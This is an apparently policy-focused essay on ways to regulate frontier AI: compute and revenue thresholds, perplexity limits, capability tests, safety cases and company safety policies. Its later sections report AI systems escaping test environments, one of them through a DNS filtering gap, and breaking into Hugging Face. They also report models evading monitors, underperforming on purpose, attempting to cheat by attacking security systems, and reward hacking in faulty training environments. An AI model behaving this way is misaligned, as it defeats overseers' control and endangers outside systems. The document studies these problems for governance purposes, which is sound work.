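Distillation makes the undercounting worse. A developer trains a small model on text written by a large one, and the small model gains much of the large one's skill. If the example model writes 2 × 10^12 word-pieces for a student with 2 × 10^10 parameters, training the student takes 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP. Under the AI Act's introductory text, the computation used to generate training text counts as well. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each word-piece, because there is no backward step, so writing the text adds 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP. The total is still less than a fifth of the EU's threshold, because it excludes the 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP used to train the teacher.

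New York's 2025 bill explicitly covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the computing for the distillation cost more than $5 million. That would include a careful commercial effort, but our student model would probably cost too little to be covered.

C also leaves out the computation used to run the model after training. A model can often solve harder problems if it works on them for longer, or makes many attempts and keeps the best. Once the example model has written 4.5 × 10^13 word-pieces, three times as many as it read in training, running it has taken as much computation as training it did. Aguirre proposes capping computation for operation as well as for training. That makes sense for a single enormous system, but it is harder to apply when millions of customers use a model, mostly for small tasks such as writing an email.

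### Why legislators use it anyway

A developer knows how much compute a training run will use before it starts, because the company has to choose the model's size (N) and the amount of training data (D) and find the chips. A regulator can therefore ask for the figure while the model is still a plan. This advantage is hard to replace, since a test of ability needs a system to test. If a superintelligence might be dangerous as soon as it exists, a rule that applies only after such a test may come too late.

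Outsiders can also check, to some extent, how many operations a developer used to train a model. Scher and colleagues point out that frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips made by few companies, and that data centres use a lot of electricity. The number of operations doesn't depend on the model's cooperation, whereas a model might underperform on a test, deliberately or because the tester prompted it badly.

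How much a threshold's ageing matters depends on what the threshold is for. If crossing it only triggers an examination of the model, a low threshold leads to some unnecessary examinations, and legislators can be cautious. The MIRI treaty uses the threshold as a legal limit, so setting it too low forbids useful work and setting it too high permits what the treaty exists to prevent. Any threshold for superintelligence would be a guess, but a guess is much easier to defend when it triggers an inspection than when it determines what is legal.

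### Covering the developer

The other approach is to regulate companies above a certain size, whatever they build. This avoids several of the problems with regulating by compute. If a rule covers everything Anthropic makes, it doesn't matter whether a model is large or distilled, or whether customers ever see it. The regulator starts with a short list of companies, and a start-up with 30 employees is usually exempt.

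A revenue test would miss small or secretive builders such as Safe Superintelligence. Ilya Sutskever, who signed OpenAI's 2023 proposal, co-founded it after leaving OpenAI, and investors valued it at $32 billion in 2025, when it had no product. California's test also uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a company that earned $400 million last year could train the best model in the world this year and not face the heavier duties until January.

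A spending test would cover Safe Superintelligence, which has to pay for its computing. It would work less well for a government laboratory with a secret budget, and it would miss someone who stole a finished model, because theft costs very little compared with training. A threshold for spending on a single model would also become outdated, as a compute threshold does. On the assumption above, a $100 million training run would cost about $11 million two years later.

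People who modify other people's models are also hard to cover with a rule. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies one of the most capable models takes on the developer's obligations if the change uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the example model, that threshold is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, and removing a model's safeguards takes far less compute.

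Drafters can combine tests, and whether they join them with "and" or "or" makes a large difference. California's heavier duties apply only when both compute and revenue are high. Suppose each test alone would miss 30% of the dangerous systems, and that the misses were unrelated. A rule requiring both would miss 51%, while a rule requiring either would miss 9% but cover many more harmless systems. In practice the misses are probably related, since a secretive group with an efficient method would have little revenue and use little compute, and so would escape both tests.

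## Measuring how capable a system is

Training compute has become a poor guide to what a model can do. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less compute to train than the 10^26 FLOP threshold in California's law. In November and December, OpenAI and Anthropic argued publicly about a different measure, perplexity, which scores how well a model predicts text.

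### How perplexity works

A company starts by training a model on a huge amount of text to predict each word-piece from the ones before it. This stage is called pretraining, and it produces a base model. At every point in a text, the base model gives each possible next piece a probability, and its score depends on the probability it gave to the piece that actually came next.

Take the text "dogs chase cats", with one piece per word and invented probabilities:

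| Word | Probability the model gave it | Negative natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| dogs | 1/8 | 2.079 |
| chase | 1/4 | 1.386 |
| cats | 1/2 | 0.693 |

The loss is the average of the last column, and perplexity is the exponential of the loss:

loss = (2.079 + 1.386 + 0.693) / 3 = 1.386

perplexity = e^1.386 = 4

So the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice between four equally likely words. If it had given each correct word a probability of 1/2, its loss would be 0.693 and its perplexity 2. A model that gave each correct word a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

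Because of the logarithm, confident mistakes raise perplexity sharply. If the model had given "cats" a probability of 1/1,000 instead of 1/2, its perplexity on these three words would rise from 4 to about 32.

Predicting text well is mathematically the same as compressing it well. An ideal compressor needs three bits to store a word with a probability of 1/8, two bits for 1/4 and one bit for 1/2. A better predictor gives higher probabilities to the words that actually appear, so the same text can be stored in less space.

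### Pachocki's proposal

On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed using perplexity to compare developers and to set shared safety standards. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) describes most modern AI methods as ways of using the intelligence that comes from training a very good compressor. Pachocki also published the losses of OpenAI's base models since GPT-3.5, figures that companies usually keep secret.

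A Chinese news report, 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线*, lists the abilities that Pachocki matches to points on the curve:

| Loss | What appeared |
|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | Effective step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and advanced mathematics |
| About 0.76 | Solutions to long-standing open problems in mathematics |
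| 0.68 to 0.70 | Not reached yet |

Pachocki expects more transformative abilities in the 0.68 to 0.70 range but doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", and not to cross a limit until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example is a successor to the current monitoring method, in which people or other models read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes the passage in full. OpenAI's call for evolving limits on AI, eight days later, builds on the same idea.

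The measure sums up a broad range of abilities in one number, and it doesn't top out as quickly as ordinary tests do. Developers can also calculate it before reinforcement learning, the later training stage in which they reward a model for good results. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), by the Chinese AI news outlet 机器之心, gives these as Pachocki's reasons for favoring the measure, along with the hope that a falling loss will be an early sign of abilities nobody has tested for yet.

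The warning might be short. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, fitted a trend to OpenAI's figures. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. OpenAI's newest internal model has a loss of 0.732. A successor would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months at the recent pace, or almost a year and a half at the old one. Only a few models define the recent trend, so neither estimate deserves much confidence.

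Nobody could have drawn up the table of abilities in advance. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote of the curve, "Not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where." Developers who chose 0.70 as a limit would be guessing which abilities lie beyond it.

According to 杨, Pachocki also admits that nobody knows the lowest possible loss on a given text. Some of any text is unpredictable even in principle, because the writer could have chosen another word. If the lowest possible loss on OpenAI's test text were 0.60, a fall from 0.76 to 0.68 would halve the avoidable loss, from 0.16 to 0.08. If it were 0.30, the same fall would reduce the avoidable loss by only about a sixth. Near the lowest possible loss, a tiny improvement in the score could accompany a huge gain in ability.

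### Units and test text

A loss figure needs units, because its value depends on the base of the logarithm. In the example above, the loss is 1.386 with natural logarithms and 2 with base-2 logarithms, but the perplexity is 4 either way. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual for this measure, GPT-3.5 had a perplexity of about 2.7 and the latest models are at about 2.1. The middle of Pachocki's next range would be a perplexity of 2, equivalent to the uncertainty of a coin toss.

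Those numbers are so low partly because OpenAI tests its models on computer code, which is easier to predict than a novel because it follows strict rules and repeats itself a lot. OpenAI uses a fixed sample of its own code and keeps it out of the models' training data.

Perplexity also depends on how a company splits text into pieces. Suppose another company split "dogs chase cats" into six pieces instead of three, and its model gave the whole text the same overall probability, 1/64. Its loss per piece would be 0.693 and its perplexity 2, half the original, though its predictions were no better. According to Davidmanheim, Anthropic uses many more pieces per word than OpenAI, which makes its perplexity look lower. OpenAI's own curve may have the same problem, because the company changed its way of splitting text when it went from GPT-4 to GPT-4o. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*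 (thezvi, 2026) reports a concern that the figures don't correct for this change.

On 4 December Anthropic published its own loss curve, which runs from 0.313 for Claude 1 in 2023 to 0.225 for an internal model in November 2026. Each company measures loss on its own data in its own units, so only the shapes of the two curves can be compared. Plotting both companies' figures on one chart would make Claude 1 look far ahead of anything OpenAI has built.

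An outside assessor could make companies' losses comparable by testing every base model on the same recent, secret text and dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of the number of tokens. In reply to Davidmanheim's point, several people at OpenAI said such adjustments were not hard. But the assessor would need access to each base model, which companies guard closely, and would still have to choose the text.

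The choice of test text may matter less than it seems. The philosopher Toby Ord objected that recent models train more on code, so a test on code makes them look better than they are. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured models on web pages, code and a miscellaneous mixture, using only text newer than the models' training data. Scores on the three correlated strongly. OpenAI acknowledges that its test sample is small, and a larger one would help show whether the sharp bend in its curve is real.

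### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's co-founder and chief science officer, published the company's curve along with an argument against OpenAI's plan. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss "an excellent research tool" and welcomes Pachocki's openness, but finds three drawbacks in using loss as a limit.

#### What reinforcement learning adds

Reinforcement learning can make a model far more capable, but the loss doesn't reflect this because developers measure it on the base model. Kaplan shows this by comparing the loss of OpenAI's models with their scores on Anthropic's version of the *Epoch Capabilities Index*, a scale from the research group Epoch AI that combines many tests into one number.

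| Model | Loss on OpenAI's code | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Three Anthropic models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, also have nearly the same loss, while their index scores rise from 130 to 140.5. According to Faisal, Kaplan concludes that a model's loss usually indicates the least it can do, but not the most.

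OpenAI's loss curve barely moved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A limit set just below GPT-4's loss would have interfered with very little of the company's progress in that time. In early 2025, just as companies were turning to other methods, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) warned that laws on frontier AI mostly assumed better models would come from larger-scale pretraining. Pretraining sped up again in 2026. A rule that measured only one stage of training would have missed most of the progress in one period or the other.

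Kaplan's figures are a convincing argument against a limit on loss alone, but Pachocki also asked for "other measurements" and acknowledges that later training can greatly improve a model without lowering its perplexity. Their disagreement is over whether loss should be the main measure, which is a narrower dispute than the headlines suggest.

#### Gaming the score

Companies usually want their models to score well, but a limit on perplexity would give them a reason to want the base model to score badly. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that gave the letter Z a probability of zero would have infinite perplexity on any text containing a Z, yet could still excel at everything else.

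A milder trick would be enough to make a model appear less capable. Suppose a model had an average loss of 0.70, and its developer got it to give almost no probability to one word-piece in every thousand, raising the loss on each of those pieces to about 60. The average would rise by 0.06, to 0.76, making the model appear no better than the current generation. An assessor who looked at individual predictions would catch this.

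Subtler distortions are harder to catch because they resemble ordinary engineering choices. For example, a developer might change how it winds down training or train the model towards a slightly different goal. 机器之心 reports Kaplan as saying that these changes cost almost nothing commercially, since no customer buys a model for its pretraining loss. But a company that wanted to look worse on tests of the finished product would have to sell a worse product or lie.

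Davidmanheim thinks pretraining perplexity is harder to game than most plausible measures, unless someone sabotages it. But a company facing a limit worth billions of dollars has a reason to sabotage the measurement.

#### A possibly riskier kind of training

If companies can't improve their base models, they will probably train smaller ones with much more reinforcement learning. Kaplan thinks this could be more dangerous. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, which are practice tasks with automatic rewards. If one of them rewards the wrong thing, intensive training can teach the model to maximize its score instead of doing what people wanted. Some recent incidents Anthropic has reported were connected with faulty environments.

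He supports this with automated audits of four Claude models that went through similar later training. Their scores for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, were 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, which has the weakest base, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2, which has the strongest base.

Kaplan treats this evidence as preliminary. The audits covered only four models, all from one company. Fable 5.2 was also the best at noticing that it might be in a test, so it may have behaved well because it recognised the audit. The worry is about how much reinforcement learning a model gets, but the audits compared stronger and weaker base models. An experiment that gave the same base model different amounts of reinforcement learning would be more informative.

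However, OpenAI has found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves monitors with less to read. GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning had also become somewhat less legible. Kaplan replies that monitoring models can improve along with the models they watch. That may be true, but even a stronger monitor can't read reasoning that was never written down.

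### How much a perplexity limit might slow progress

Even if developers stopped improving their base models, later training would make their systems more capable. Ivanov tried to estimate how quickly capability would grow, using open-weight models, which anyone can download and measure.

He took 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with between 8 billion and 1 trillion parameters. He then fitted an equation of this form:

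index score = a + b × (loss of the base model) + c × (release date)

Here *c* is the yearly gain in the Epoch Capabilities Index among models with equally good base models, which was 6.9 points (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight reasoning models as a group gained 13.3 points a year, and *c* is 52% of that (95% interval 35% to 75%).

If the same held for the leading companies, a limit on perplexity could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov points out that this slowdown could still be worthwhile, and might even be the right amount.

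The equation accounts for 90% of the variation in scores. Leaving out some models or changing the test text made little difference to the result, although using models from a single company could change it more. He excluded one large model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, because it didn't fit on his machine.

The bigger uncertainty is whether the result would hold for the leading companies under a limit, since none of the developers of the 19 models was working under one. If perplexity were capped, companies would move staff and computing power into later training, and progress there might speed up. It could also slow down, because open-weight developers can learn from the best closed models, for example by training on their output. Some of the open-weight developers' 6.9 points may therefore depend on advances elsewhere that a limit would hold back. The estimate also assumes that nobody games the score.

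### Measuring the finished system

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and combine it with other measures. One is an index like Epoch's, calculated after all training is over, which would have ranked o3 above GPT-4.5. The index has no natural unit, though, so ten points near the bottom may not represent the same gain as ten points near the top.

Combining test scores can also hide a dangerous skill. In a simple average of 20 tests, a 40-point jump on one test raises the average by only two points. A regulator worried about cyberattacks should look at the score on the cyberattack test itself.

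Test-makers also struggle to keep up. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they grow. Measurement will get even harder as AI approaches superintelligence, because test-makers will have to write questions they can't answer themselves and find a way to mark the answers.

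#### Tests of evading monitors

Another of Kaplan's measures is whether a model can get forbidden behaviour past a safety monitor. Broadly, an assessor asks the model to attempt something forbidden in a sealed environment and counts how often the monitor notices. This test is closer to what people fear than a mathematics score is, and it applies to systems of any size, however they were built.

A model that never evades its monitor in testing may still be able to do so. If it fails in all 300 independent attempts, its true success rate could be as high as 1% at the usual 95% confidence level. A company whose agents had a million chances a day to evade the monitor would have to plan for up to 10,000 successes a day. More attempts would narrow the range of possible rates, but only if the model was trying to succeed.

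#### The share of AI research done by AI

Kaplan also wants to measure how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes a way for companies to report this. It covers how much of the research AI does, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. It includes a snapshot of Anthropic's own figures, and Anthropic plans to let outside assessors from several organisations work inside the company and monitor such figures.

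AI's share of research is hard to measure because it depends on what is counted. If AI writes 95% of a laboratory's code but people choose every experiment, its share is 95% by lines of code and zero by choice of experiments. A company could report whichever figure it preferred, so a rule would have to specify what to count.

A small change in the share of research that AI does can also matter a great deal. If AI did its part almost instantly while people did the rest at their old pace, research would go twice as fast with AI doing half the work, ten times as fast at 90%, and 20 times as fast at 95%. Experiments take time whoever runs them, so the real gains would be smaller, but the last few percentage points would still add much more speed than the first few.

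### Why a passed test may not warn of a jump

A steady improvement in a model's reliability can produce a sudden improvement in what it can do. Imagine a task with 50 steps, where one mistake ruins the result and mistakes are independent:

| Success rate on each step | Success rate on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 8% |
| 98% | 36% |
| 99% | 61% |

At the 90% stage, the model would already be doing nine steps out of ten correctly, but an assessor who tested the whole task 20 times would probably see 20 failures and conclude that the model couldn't do it. Testing the steps separately would give more warning, if the assessor knew which steps mattered.

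Trends can also change. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index began rising nearly twice as fast in April 2024, at about the time reasoning models arrived, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that this was mostly a change at OpenAI. Anthropic's progress doubled in speed about a year later.

Many people attribute Anthropic's speedup to AI coding agents helping with the research. Nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic started large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later than OpenAI did. The difference matters a lot for forecasting because a company can adopt a new training method only once, but if AI is speeding up its own development, more speedups could follow. Either way, someone who extrapolated from Anthropic's test scores in mid-2025 would have expected about half the progress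 that Anthropic went on to make.

A test result can also go out of date while the base model stays the same. GPT-4o's score of 127 gave no indication that more reinforcement learning on a base model with the same loss would produce o1, which scored 142.5. Giving a model better tools or more time to think can have a similar effect without retraining. Some abilities have no test at all. Pachocki wrote of the abilities he expects next that "we may not be testing for them today".

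Assessors can allow for some of this by testing often and leaving a margin. Anthropic's best internal models scored 175.8 on its index in August 2026 and 186.3 in November. An assessor who visited once a quarter could have missed a rise of ten points, so a rule based on those visits would need to take effect at least ten points below the level of concern.

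## Duties that begin when a capability threshold is passed

A conditional rule takes effect when an AI system gains a particular ability, so lawmakers can write it without predicting when that will happen. A law that took effect on a fixed date, such as 1 January 2030, would come too late if dangerous systems appeared in 2028, and it would cost money unnecessarily if they appeared in 2045. For a conditional rule to work, however, someone has to notice when a system gains the ability.

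### One rule written out in full

A complete conditional rule names an ability, a test for it, a safeguard, and what happens if the safeguard is missing. Most existing examples come from AI companies' voluntary policies, such as OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). OpenAI sets two thresholds for each danger it tracks. A model that reaches "High" needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development too. Here is a rule built on its Critical threshold for cybersecurity, with an invented test and safeguard:

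> If outside experts give an AI model every useful tool and conclude that it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, its developer must run it only on computers cut off from the internet. A monitor must alert staff within 30 minutes of dangerous behaviour. A developer without these measures must stop training and running the model.

| Part | In the example | How it can fail |
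|---|---|---|
| Ability | Exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems | Lawyers argue over "many", or the model is dangerous in a way nobody listed |
| Test | Judgment of outside experts | The experts miss the ability, or the model hides it |
| Safeguard | Isolation and a 30-minute alarm | The isolation has a hole, or 30 minutes is too long |
| Consequence | Stop training and running the model | Nobody enforces the stop, or the developer rewrites the rule first |

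OpenAI's own version doesn't specify the safeguards for a Critical model. Instead, the company promised to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards that would be good enough. That was honest, since nobody in 2025 knew what such a model would need. But it meant that OpenAI would have to write the most important part of the rule when a delay would hurt the company most.

The example also doesn't cover cases where experts can't tell whether a model has passed the threshold. In February, Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". If a rule applies only once the developer is sure that its model has crossed the threshold, uncertainty delays the safeguards. A stricter rule would apply unless the developer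 could show that its model was below the threshold.

### What the companies promised, and what they dropped

In 2023, METR helped develop the idea of duties that begin at a capability threshold. One of METR's collaborators recalls in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the main goal was to create "forcing functions". If a company stated in its policy that it wasn't safe to train a model with ability X without safeguard Y, its staff would have a reason to work urgently on Y.

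Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. In a later edition, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company described it as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. OpenAI followed in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Since then Anthropic and OpenAI have dropped or loosened several promises:

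| Date | Company | Earlier position | Later position |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic | Keep a sixfold buffer below each threshold | Make informal estimates of how fast models will improve |
| March 2025 | Anthropic | Define tests for the next safety level before reaching it | Review all the thresholds after each upgrade of the safeguards |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Track persuasion as a severe risk | Leave persuasion out of the framework |
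| April 2025 | OpenAI | No exception for what rivals do | May adjust safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without similar ones |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Don't train or deploy without adequate safeguards | Promise to delay only in certain competitive situations |

The last and biggest change is that Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. It still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It also promises a delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make a strong case for safety, and its own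 safeguards are worse. In the ordinary case, a close race with at least one careless competitor, Anthropic promises reports and effort but no delay.

Anthropic's two biology thresholds show the difference. The lower one covers models that could significantly help someone with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. For these models, Anthropic promises to keep its existing protections, including filters that block dangerous answers and rewards for people who find ways around them. The higher threshold covers models that could replace the rare experts needed to design new weapons. Anthropic thinks the industry should be able to keep out even well-funded attackers at that point, but it promises only to extend protections at least as strong as its current ones to more uses of its own models.

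*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the policy research group GovAI, concludes that being honest about constraints is better than making a promise Anthropic won't keep. GovAI also worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

OpenAI's exception for rivals has the same logic. According to *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025), the exception reflected growing pressure to release models quickly. OpenAI's leaders also have the final say over its internal safety advisers, according to the company's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, ailabwatch found the 2025 version clearer than the original but not much of a commitment, because OpenAI hadn't specified how sure it had to be that a safeguard worked.

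OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework, saying it didn't fit the framework's definition of severe harm. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi was unconvinced. Five months after OpenAI's change, in September 2025, Google DeepMind instead added a threshold to its Frontier Safety Framework for models that could manipulate people on a large scale. It calls its thresholds "critical capability levels" and promises a safety review before it releases a model that reaches one. Like the other two companies, it says some of its measures may depend on whether competitors adopt them.

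### How the promises fared in 2026

OpenAI had advance warning that its models were approaching its High threshold for cybersecurity. In August 2025 its GPT-5 model scored 27% on a capture-the-flag exercise, a hacking contest on practice systems. By November a newer model scored 76%, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). OpenAI began planning as though every new model might reach High, and in February 2026 it released the first model it treated as High.

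In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from it and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had no monitor running on the model involved. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports Pachocki's explanation that the company had underestimated what the model could do. Any rule that requires safeguards only for capable models has this weakness, because a developer that underestimates a model will also underprotect it.

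#### Astra and the Critical threshold

Astra, a different model that was then unreleased, was the first test of OpenAI's promise to halt. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical. The company paused only the work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security controls, which was less than the halt in its framework. OpenAI could reply that it hadn't yet confirmed the result and was specifying the missing safeguards.

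OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, gave more detail. After the Hugging Face break-in, the company had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned training run was still on hold. It had also extended its monitoring, which used computing power equal to roughly 20% of that used to run the monitored models. OpenAI planned to revise the framework as well.

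The large run restarted on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra was Critical and judged its safeguards good enough for release. OpenAI released the model two days later. In the 27 days since its first warning, the company had worked out what safeguards a Critical model needed, built them, and decided that they were sufficient.

Some evidence supported the decision. In a test of tricks for getting round its training, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also gave both models very hard hacking tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Sol tried to cheat in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. However, these were OpenAI's own tests, and other safeguards would still have to catch the 8.5% of forbidden requests that Astra didn't refuse.

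#### The Preparedness team

When a framework's wording leaves so much to judgment, the people who apply it matter more. In August the Financial Times reported that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied the report. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the company as saying that its leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all report to its head of safety.

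Neither side disputes that senior staff in existing teams now handle the separate risks, so the argument is partly about what counts as disbanding. Dividing the risks this way might make it harder to see how they combine, for example when a model is good at both hacking and AI research. But whoever was doing the work in August did warn about Astra.

#### The September pause

On 20 September an internal research model escaped from a restricted training environment. While looking for information, it failed to reach a search engine directly, then used a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that turns website names into addresses, to contact a public chatbot. OpenAI announced on 25 September that it had paused training and testing of its latest generation of models, and any other use of them that involved tools.

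北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) reports that an alarm went off within 15 minutes and reached human reviewers three minutes later. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the kill switch failed. Regular shutdown drills might have found this kind of fault. OpenAI considered the incident less serious than the one in July, and customers could still use ChatGPT. It abandoned the training run, which had already penalised escapes, and planned to start a new one with more alignment work.

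This was OpenAI's second pause in three months. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, notes that the security upgrades made after the Hugging Face attack were not enough. OpenAI later wrote that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

A leading company will sometimes stop training even when no law requires it, which some critics of voluntary policies would not have predicted. But both pauses followed escapes, and neither began because a model had failed a capability test. Anthropic responded similarly after finding three escapes in more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs. It moved about 150 engineers to security and reliability work and paused non-essential training.

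A rule could use escapes as a second trigger. If a model escaped from a sealed environment, its developer would have to stop similar work until it had found and fixed the cause. Nobody would need to measure how capable the model was. But the rule would take effect only after the first escape, which might be too late for a superintelligence.

#### Anthropic's biology thresholds

Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower biology threshold, according to the model's system card, a safety report published in September. In November, Anthropic judged that the more capable Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher biology threshold. The blogger thezvi agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in capability.

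Anthropic had rewritten the higher threshold in May so that it more closely matched the threat the company was worried about. Definitions do need correcting, and there is no sign that Anthropic made the change to let a model through. Still, a company that sets the threshold, revises it and then rules on its own model is asking for a lot of trust. The ruling also had fairly small consequences, because crossing the threshold would mainly have committed Anthropic to applying its existing protections more widely. This makes cheating less tempting but also limits what the threshold can achieve.

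### How early the threshold has to be

A safeguard that takes a long time to build needs an early threshold. Suppose it takes *L* months to put in place, and capability doubles every *d* months. Capability then doubles *L*/*d* times while the developer is building the safeguard. For the safeguard to be ready in time, the work has to start at

threshold = dangerous level × 2^(−*L*/*d*)

With *L* = 18 and *d* = 3, capability doubles six times during the work, so the threshold has to be at one sixty-fourth of the dangerous level.

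| Time to build the safeguard | Doubling time | Threshold, as a share of the dangerous level |
|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 3 months | 1/64 |
| 18 months | 6 months | 1/8 |
| 6 months | 3 months | 1/4 |
| 1 month | 3 months | About 4/5 |

Gaps between tests make this worse. If a developer tests its models every six months, a model might cross the threshold the day after a test, so *L* becomes 24 months and the threshold falls to 1/256. Few people would agree to spend heavily on safeguards for a model that far from danger, and it might be hard to persuade anyone that the model had anything to do with the danger.

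Anthropic once tried to address this problem with a sixfold buffer on the scale of training. If that scale doubled every three months, the buffer would give just under eight months' warning. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the buffer, and that its methods couldn't predict it with confidence. It was probably right about the methods, but it dropped the commitment while models kept improving.

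The formula assumes steady growth. If the doubling time fell from three months to a month and a half just after a model crossed the 1/64 threshold, the model would reach the dangerous level in nine months, when the 18-month safeguard was half finished. AI that speeds up AI research could cause such a change. One of OpenAI's tests for Critical self-improvement is a fivefold speedup over the 2024 pace that lasts several months. If the speedup had to last four months, the company would make as much progress as it would have made in 20 months at the 2024 pace before the condition was met. OpenAI also has an earlier warning sign, a research agent better than any human scientist, but that is harder to test.

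The formula also assumes a scale on which "twice as capable" means something, and the choice of scale can move the threshold a long way. For example, OpenAI's hacking scores rose from 27% to 76% between two models three months apart. Measured by the score itself, capability doubled about every two months. Measured by the odds of success, which rose from 0.37 to 3.17, it doubled about every month. For a safeguard that takes six months to build, the first scale puts the threshold at about an eighth of the dangerous level and the second at about 1/73. Neither doubling time is a reliable trend, because the two models were also different kinds of product.

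The gap between two capability thresholds can be measured in time, without a capability scale, at least in hindsight. OpenAI took about six months to get from its first model rated High in cybersecurity to one it couldn't rule out as Critical. If it had started an 18-month safeguard project in February 2026, the safeguard would have been ready in August 2027, about a year after the second model.

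Developers can shorten *L* by building safeguards before any threshold requires them. The other option is to stop, which takes hours or days if the off-switch works, so the threshold for stopping can be close to the danger. However, the stop has to last until the safeguard is ready. That could take 18 months, whereas OpenAI's first pause lasted two weeks.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. Engineers have long written them for nuclear plants and aircraft. Safety cases suit conditional rules because the developer has to propose safeguards and convince an examiner that they will work, so legislators don't have to guess which ones a future system will need. Anthropic has moved in this direction. It found that fixed lists of controls for future models were too rigid, and it now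 recommends that developers make "a strong argument" for safety.

Suppose a developer wants to run Astra in its research centre and claims that the model won't cause a serious cyberattack from there. It could support the claim in four ways:

- The model isn't able to carry out such an attack.
- The model can't get out of its isolated environment.
- Monitors would catch an attack in time to stop it.
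- The model wouldn't try.

Astra's Critical rating rules out the first argument. The September escape weakens the second, although it involved a different model. On the third, OpenAI admitted in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors when told to, and could deliberately do badly on tests without being caught. The fourth is the most encouraging, because Astra never took the chance to cheat. But models are getting better at recognising tests, and good behaviour in a test may not carry over to real work.

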